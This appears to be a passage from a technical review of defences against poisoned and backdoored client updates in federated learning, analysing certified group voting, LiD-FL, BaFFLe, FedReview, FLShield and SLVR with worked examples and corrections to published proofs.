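Cao and colleagues proved that, in their grouping method, a majority vote can protect a prediction even if nobody can tell which models are poisoned. In one version, the server assigns each client to exactly one of N groups according to a hash of its user ID, a random-looking number that the client can't change. Because the groups exchange nothing and the method fixes all random choices in training, a group without malicious clients produces the same model whatever happens in the other groups.

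A malicious client can therefore change only its own group's vote, and m malicious clients can change at most m votes. At worst, each changed vote moves from the winning label y to the runner-up z. If n_y and n_z are their vote counts without an attack, the prediction is safe against up to

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − [z < y]) / 2⌋

malicious clients. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and [z < y] is 1 if z comes before y in the list of classes and 0 otherwise. It is needed because ties go to the earlier class.

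Suppose 15 groups classify a handwritten 7. Eleven vote for 7, three for 1 and one for 9. Then m* = ⌊(11 − 3 − 1)/2⌋ = 3. Three malicious clients can change the vote to eight for 7 and six for 1, and the answer is still 7. A fourth can make it a tie at seven votes each, which goes to 1.

The guarantee covers backdoors because it doesn't depend on how the malicious models behave. It means only that the attack doesn't change the prediction, which may be wrong even without an attack. Cao and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that are provably safe against a given number of malicious clients. For backdoors, they measured it on images with the trigger added. The results were similar to those for untargeted attacks because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's prediction.

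With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% against 100 malicious clients. An input is protected against that many only if its predicted label leads by at least 200 votes, such as 350 to 150. The result is impressive because a typical group had only two clients, with about 120 training images between them. When the clients' data differed, certified accuracy fell to 74%. A single model trained with FedAvg is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its certified accuracy is zero against even one malicious client.

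Randomly drawn groups, which the three-part scheme uses, have a weaker guarantee because one client may belong to several groups. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, analysed this case. Let p_y and p_z be the shares of all possible groups of k clients whose models vote for y and z. The prediction is safe against m malicious clients out of n if

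p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 × C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

They certified 88% accuracy on MNIST against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, using 500 random groups of ten. For 50 clients in groups of three, the formula can certify a prediction against at most ten malicious clients, even if all 19,600 possible groups agree. Vote shares are also hard to estimate from only a few groups. In Cao and colleagues' later experiments on HAR, 15 random groups were too few to certify any prediction against even one malicious client.

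### How local selection cancels the guarantee

Mazetto and Zarpelão write that a malicious client "can only affect the groups to which it belongs". This is true only in the first round, because clients that adopt a poisoned model then spread the poison to other groups.

The proof by Cao and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires a group of honest clients to produce the same model with or without an attack. Suppose every client in group 1 is honest, but one adopts the backdoored candidate from group 15. That client trains the candidate on clean data, which may leave the backdoor in place, and uploads the result to group 1. Group 1's next candidate then differs from the one it would have produced without the attacker, so its vote may differ too.

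In the example with 15 groups, the lead of 11 votes to 3 was safe against three malicious clients. With local selection, one malicious client may be able to influence all 15 votes. The winning label would then need a lead of more than 30 votes to be safe, but only 15 votes are cast. No prediction is therefore guaranteed against even one malicious client, and drawing disjoint groups would not restore the guarantee.

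An attack could still fail without the guarantee, since averaging may disable a weak backdoor that only one member of a group adopts. But most clients would choose the backdoored candidate with 92% accuracy, so in many groups every member could adopt it. An experiment could place one backdoor attacker in the three-part scheme and count how many of the final models respond to the trigger, with and without selection.

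The guarantee would still hold if disjoint groups trained without exchanging models and clients used their validation data only after training, to choose a model for themselves. However, the certificate would cover only the vote, not the model a client chose. The groups would also lose the benefit of learning from one another.

A compromise would be to let clients select models only within blocks of groups. Suppose the server divides 15 disjoint groups into five blocks of three, and clients receive candidates only from their own block until training ends. A malicious client can then change at most three votes. By the same argument as before, the lead of 11 to 3 is safe against ⌊(11 − 3 − 1)/6⌋ = 1 malicious client, compared with three when the groups train separately and none when every client can adopt any candidate. Larger blocks would let good models spread further, but each malicious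 client could change more votes.

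## Private choice, shared votes and dishonest clients

In local selection, each client chooses only for itself. A malicious client that picks a bad candidate affects only its own next upload, and it could upload harmful parameters anyway. Honest clients don't have to trust other clients' scores, but each must rely on its own few dozen or few hundred examples.

Other designs combine the clients' judgements to decide which models everyone trains. This pools more validation data but lets malicious clients influence which models the honest ones train. If nine clients report an accuracy of 0.90 and a malicious one reports 0, the average falls to 0.81, while the median stays at 0.90. Most shared designs therefore count votes or discard extreme scores, and they depend on the number of malicious voters staying below some limit.

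### Malicious clients that pick the worst model

Mazetto and Zarpelão tested the three-part scheme against malicious clients that adopted the candidate with the lowest F1-score instead of the highest. They used MNIST with 50 clients and 25 groups of three. Performance stayed stable until about half the clients were malicious, then dropped sharply, but it was always better than with plain FedAvg.

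They attribute the limit of one half to the final vote. They argue that while most clients are honest, honest clients will have selected and trained most of the final models, which then outvote the others. They compare this with Byzantine fault tolerance, the theory of how computers can agree when some of them are faulty. (They give the classical limit as fewer than two thirds faulty, presumably a slip for one third.) The comparison is weak because the voters here are models, and an honest majority of clients doesn't guarantee that most groups are clean.

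A limit near one half can still arise in another way, if an average of three models works as long as two of them are good. With 20 malicious clients, 65% of groups have at least two honest members, and with 25 malicious clients exactly half do. Most of the final models would therefore fail once malicious clients are a majority. But this assumes that attackers upload bad models with parameters of ordinary size. An attacker that scales up its parameters can ruin an average on its own. Only groups with no malicious members then produce good models, and the limit falls to about ten malicious clients, or 20%.

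### A list of models kept by vote

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, adapt list-decodable learning, which settles for a short list with at least one good answer on it. Their server keeps a list of q global models. In each round:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and the client trains that model.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models, and sends the list to all clients.
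3. Each client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its local validation set. Malicious clients vote as they like.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

LiD-FL uses a shared vote during training, but after the last round each client privately picks one of the q remaining models using its own data.

The list has to be long enough for the honest clients' votes to keep a model on it. Let g be the honest share of n clients, and suppose that all gn honest clients vote for the same model. The least popular of the q + 1 models can't have more than the average number of votes, n/(q + 1). The honest clients' favourite therefore stays on the list if gn > n/(q + 1), or q + 1 > 1/g. The smallest such whole number q is the whole part of 1/g. If the honest clients split their votes between several models, at least one of these stays, because the server drops only one model per round.

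With 35 clients, seven of them honest, 1/g is 5. A list of four models would be too short, because the 28 malicious clients could give seven votes to each of four other candidates and tie them with the honest clients' favourite. With a list of five, they would have to do this for five other candidates, which would take 35 votes. When more than half the clients are honest, a single model is enough.

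### What the convergence theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that the list always keeps a model that improves towards the best possible one, up to a remaining error. They assume the following:

- The clients' data are IID, and all clients have equal amounts.
- The loss is strongly convex and smooth, with its curvature between α and β.
- The random noise in the gradients has a variance of at most σ².
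- Each client's estimate of a model's loss is within η of the true value with probability at least p, independently of the other clients.
- The chosen client takes one gradient step with learning rate 1/β.

Let f be the average loss on the honest clients' data, w₀ the initial model and w* the best possible one. If there are enough clients, then after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δT, the list contains a model w_T with

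E[f(w_T) − f(w*)] ≤ exp(−αg(1 − δ)T/(βq)) × (f(w₀) − f(w*)) + q(4ηβ + σ²)/(2αg(1 − δ)).

Here δ is the chance that the vote fails in a given round. (The published theorem has 1 − δ in the numerator of the last term, but the proof leads to the denominator. The difference is tiny when δ is small.)

The first term shrinks at a rate set by g/q, because a round is sure to be useful only if the server draws the best model on the list and an honest client to train it. This happens in one round out of five with 60% malicious clients and q = 2, and in one out of 25 with 80% and q = 5.

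The second term never shrinks. Clients with imperfect scores may replace the best model with one that is up to 2η worse, and this can happen many times between useful rounds. With 60% malicious clients and β/α = 10, validation errors alone can contribute up to 100η. Even a modest η requires a lot of data. By the paper's formula, a client needs about 1,060 validation examples to estimate a loss between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 with 99% probability.

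The condition on the number of clients contains a more serious slip. The published version is

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(g·p^(q+1) − 1/(q + 1))),

but the proof drops a square when it applies Hoeffding's inequality. With s = p^(q+1) − 1/((q + 1)g), the condition should be n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2gs²). For 60% malicious clients, p = 0.99 and a 5% chance of any failed vote in 1,500 rounds, the published condition requires 95 clients and the corrected one about 690. The experiments used 35. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work, but its guarantee doesn't reach the experiments, some of which also used neural networks with non-convex losses.

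### Results with 60% malicious clients

For the main tests, Liu and colleagues used a twentieth of the handwritten characters in FEMNIST, which has 62 classes. They split the images randomly among 35 clients, leaving each with an average of about 207 for validation. With 21 malicious clients, the list had two models. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks, including label flipping, reversed updates and Little Is Enough (LIE), which stays within the spread of honest updates.

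| Method | Linear classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 2% | 1% |
| Median of each parameter | 2% | 1% |
| Limiting the size of updates | 1% | 0% |
| LiD-FL | 55% | 71% |

The other methods need an honest majority, so their collapse is expected. They did better than LiD-FL only when the attackers sent random noise. In that case, limiting the size of updates gave 78% with the convolutional network, against 71% for LiD-FL. LiD-FL learns from one client per round, while the other methods can average out the noise.

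When 80% of clients were malicious, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy with the linear classifier was 49%. For the convolutional network, most of the published figures at 80% are identical to those at 60%, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

In all these tests the malicious clients also voted for the model with the highest loss. This wastes votes, so it is not the most damaging strategy available to them. With three candidates, the honest clients give 14 votes to the best model and the malicious clients give 21 to the worst, so the server drops the one in between and keeps both the good model and the poisoned one on the list.

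Attackers can do more harm when honest clients disagree. Suppose eight honest clients vote for the best model and six for a slightly damaged one. The attackers can give three votes to the damaged model and 18 to a ruined one. The best model then has 8 votes, the damaged one 9 and the ruined one 18, so the server drops the best model.

Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by having malicious clients vote at random for any model except the one with the lowest loss. Accuracy barely changed in most cases, and with the linear classifier it stayed between 56% and 58%, but with the convolutional network under LIE it fell from 72% to 60%. Subtle poisoning is the most likely to split honest clients' votes, so planned malicious votes might do more damage than random ones.

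Every client tested both models on its own test data, and Liu and colleagues averaged each model's results over all clients and reported the higher average. Reporting the best of several scores always overstates accuracy a little, but the effect is small here because there were only two models and about 4,000 test images. A larger problem is that a client in a real system doesn't have these averages and must choose the better model using only its own 207 or so validation images. This is easy when the other model is ruined. If the other model is only slightly damaged, or has a backdoor, some clients will choose it, and the published accuracy doesn't reflect the harm to them.

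### How many objections should reject a model

In BaFFLe, the defence that compares errors by class, ten randomly chosen clients judge each new global model, and the server rejects the model if at least Q of them object. Suppose two of the ten are malicious and the other eight always judge correctly. Q must be at least 3, or the two malicious clients could block a clean model. Only the eight honest clients can be relied on to object to a poisoned model, so Q can be at most 8.

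Honest clients with unusual data also make mistakes. If up to e of the eight may be wrong about a model, a clean model can draw 2 + e objections and a poisoned one as few as 8 − e. The quorum must therefore satisfy

2 + e < Q ≤ 8 − e.

With one mistake, any Q from 4 to 7 works. With two, only 5 and 6 work, and with three, no quorum works. In general, a quorum can work only if malicious and mistaken validators together make up less than half of all validators.

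Andreina and colleagues derive an equivalent condition but later use a weaker one. After finding that up to half the validators missed an adaptive attack, they estimated that the system could tolerate fewer than 3.33 malicious validators, meaning up to three. This estimate leaves out false alarms, and no whole-number quorum would work with three malicious validators. If half of the seven honest validators missed the attack, Q would have to be above 3 and at most 3.5. With two malicious validators, four of the eight honest ones would object, one short of the quorum of five used in the main experiments. A quorum of four would catch the attack, but two false alarms from honest clients would then let the two malicious validators block a clean model.

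Andreina and colleagues tried quorums from 3 to 9. Quorums from 5 to 7 worked best on CIFAR-10, and every quorum worked on FEMNIST, where all the validators noticed the attack. None of these experiments included dishonest votes.

The number of malicious validators also varies from round to round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, ten validators chosen at random include more than two of them 32% of the time and five or more 2.5% of the time. With a quorum of five, five malicious validators can reject a clean model even if every honest validator accepts it. A wrongly rejected model wastes one round of training, so an attacker who can do this once every 40 rounds does little harm. Accepting a poisoned model is worse, but if honest validators make no mistakes, it requires at least six malicious validators, which happens 0.4% of the time.

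### Judging each client's contribution

BaFFLe rejects all of a round's updates when one client poisons the aggregate, so an attacker who takes part in every round could stop training. Three other methods use clients' data to remove individual updates and keep the rest.

In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), ten clients typically train in each round, and the server sends their updates one by one to ten other clients for review. Each reviewer applies every update to the global model, computes the loss on its own training data and ranks the updates. It also estimates how many are poisoned by counting the losses that exceed the median by more than the typical deviation from the median. The server takes the median of these estimates. If it is three, for example, the server counts how many reviewers rank each update among their three worst, removes the three updates with the most votes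 and averages the others.

If honest losses spread evenly around their median, about a quarter of them exceed this threshold even when nobody attacks. Discarding these updates seems to do little harm, since without an attack FedReview was within a point of FedAvg on all four datasets.

The malicious clients, 20% of the total, sent the average update reversed and multiplied by five. As reviewers, they ranked malicious updates above honest ones. FedReview reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for FedAvg without an attack and 66% for the best other defence. On EMNIST, it reached 79%, compared with 63% for the best other defence. When clients' data differed, reviewers scored updates on class-balanced samples, and accuracy was usually 2 to 4 points below that of FedAvg without an attack.

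Zheng and colleagues note that when 20% of clients are malicious, malicious reviewers outnumber honest ones in less than 1% of rounds. Over the 100 rounds of their experiments, though, there would be about a one in three chance of this happening at least once.

Reviewers in FedReview see exactly what each client uploaded, which may reveal its data. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) sends validators blended models instead. In one version, the server builds a blend for each client, giving 25% of the weight to that client's update and 75% to other updates that point in a similar direction. In another, it groups similar updates and averages each group.

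Validators report how much each blend lowers the loss on each class compared with the previous global model. The server discards reports that are unlike the rest and averages the others. It then judges each blend by its worst class, so that good results on nine classes don't offset damage to the tenth. It keeps the better half of the blends, limits the size of the original updates that went into them, and averages those updates.

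Reporting by class also makes honest validators easier to compare. In a test where half of each client's data came from a single class, reports from clients with different main classes were almost as similar to each other as reports from clients with the same main class.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 40% of clients were malicious, and some of these relabelled cars as trucks. FedAvg's model recognised only 51% of cars, while the two versions of FLShield recognised 81% and 84%. A backdoor that worked 66% of the time under FedAvg worked less than 2% of the time under FLShield. FLShield could detect this backdoor using clean data because training on triggered images left the malicious models with a higher loss on ordinary images. When attackers used few enough triggered images to pass the check, their backdoor failed even under FedAvg. An attacker with more clean data than an honest client might avoid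 this trade-off.

Kabir and colleagues also let malicious validators tailor their reports to pass as honest while favouring malicious updates. The backdoor's success rate never exceeded 2.5%, but the defence depended on filtering the reports. In a test with label flipping, the server caught every malicious update with the filter and only 10% without it.

Keeping half of the updates assumes that at most half are malicious in each round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, more than five are malicious about 15% of the time. In those rounds, the server has to keep at least one malicious update even if the validators judge every update correctly.

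*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids showing individual models to anyone. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result without learning the inputs. For example, a client can split the number 7 into 12, 30 and −35 and give one piece to each of three computers. If the pieces are suitably random, one piece reveals nothing about the number, but the computers can still add and multiply hidden numbers by working together on their pieces.

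Clients split up both their updates and some of their labelled data in this way. If m clients may be malicious, the computers measure how much each update raises accuracy on the data of 2m + 1 randomly chosen clients. For each update, they drop the highest and lowest m/2 scores and average the rest. They aggregate the best-scoring updates, leaving out any that are unusually large, and reveal only the resulting model.

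A committee of 2m + 1 always has an honest majority, but trimming can still leave some malicious scores in place. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the committee has 21 members and the computers trim five scores on each side. If at least six members are malicious and give a malicious update the maximum score, at least one of those scores remains after trimming. This happens in 0.5% of committees. With 20 malicious clients and committees of 41, more than ten members are malicious 12% of the time. Using the median instead would close this gap.

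SLVR still performed well when Choi and colleagues let malicious clients assign the most extreme scores possible and adapt their updates to the defence. With 10% of clients malicious, it reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds, while four simpler checks suited to secure aggregation reached between 12% and 29%. With 20% malicious, SLVR reached 72% after 1,000 rounds.

The drawback is that checking accuracy is slow. With 20 clients, a mid-sized image model and only ten validation examples per client, one round's check took seven minutes on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a slower one. Much of this work could run in parallel on better hardware, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and federations remain a problem.

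The table compares these designs with local selection.

| Method | What clients see | What clients contribute | What this decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local selection | Every group's average | No report | The client's own next model |
| LiD-FL | The whole list, including one client's latest work | One vote | Which model the server drops |
| BaFFLe | The new global model and earlier ones | Accept or reject | Whether the server keeps the new model |
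| FedReview | Every update separately | A ranking and an estimated number of poisoned updates | Which updates the server removes |
| FLShield | Blends of several updates | Change in loss for each class | Which updates the server keeps |
| SLVR | Only the final aggregate | Hidden validation data | Which updates enter the aggregate |

### What an average over three clients reveals

Clients in federated learning keep their data, but their uploads can still leak it. An attacker who knows the model a client received and the one it sent back can search for training examples that would have produced the same change. The usual protection is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the clients' uploads without seeing any single one.

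This protection rules out most of the defences above in their basic form. A server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot forward individual ones to reviewers or blend similar ones. Kabir and colleagues offer a more elaborate version of FLShield for a server that clients don't trust with their updates. BaFFLe works well with secure aggregation because its validators judge only the finished global model. In LiD-FL, only one client trains in each round, so there are no other updates to combine with its own. Every client receives the list containing the model before and after training, and can subtract one from the other to get that client's exact update.

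The three-part scheme could use secure aggregation within each group, since the server needs only the groups' averages when it combines models by FedAvg. A client in several groups would have to send a separately protected upload for each. But an average over three clients gives each client little privacy, and the scheme sends it to everyone. A malicious member can multiply the average by three and subtract its own upload to get the sum of the other two. Two colluding members can compute the third member's model exactly. They can also work out its update by trying each of the 15 candidates it could have started from, since they know them all.

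If ten of 50 clients collude and 15 groups of three are chosen at random, there is a 76% chance that at least one group has two colluders and one honest client. The groups never change, so the honest client in such a group is exposed in every round.

Independent inclusion, the alternative grouping rule, is worse. With an average of three clients per group, 14% of groups have exactly one member, so the group's "average" is that client's model. There is a 90% chance that at least one of 15 groups has a single member. The server then sends that client's unprotected model to all 50 clients in every round, without any attack or collusion. A minimum group size would prevent this.

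An exposed model doesn't always reveal readable data. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from updates based on batches of 16, since the attack needs small batches to succeed. An MNIST client in the three-part scheme makes many passes over 1,000 images, which should make reconstruction much harder. In Kabir and colleagues' tests, images reconstructed from FLShield's blends were unrecognisable even when the attacker knew the labels. However, the tests of individually built blends used 25 and 50 clients, so they provide little evidence that averaging over three clients is enough to prevent reconstruction.

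Larger groups would protect clients better but make clean candidates rarer. If ten of 50 clients are malicious and each group has ten members, nine members would have to collude to expose the tenth, which is extremely unlikely. However, the chance that at least one of 15 groups is clean falls from almost 100% to 73%.
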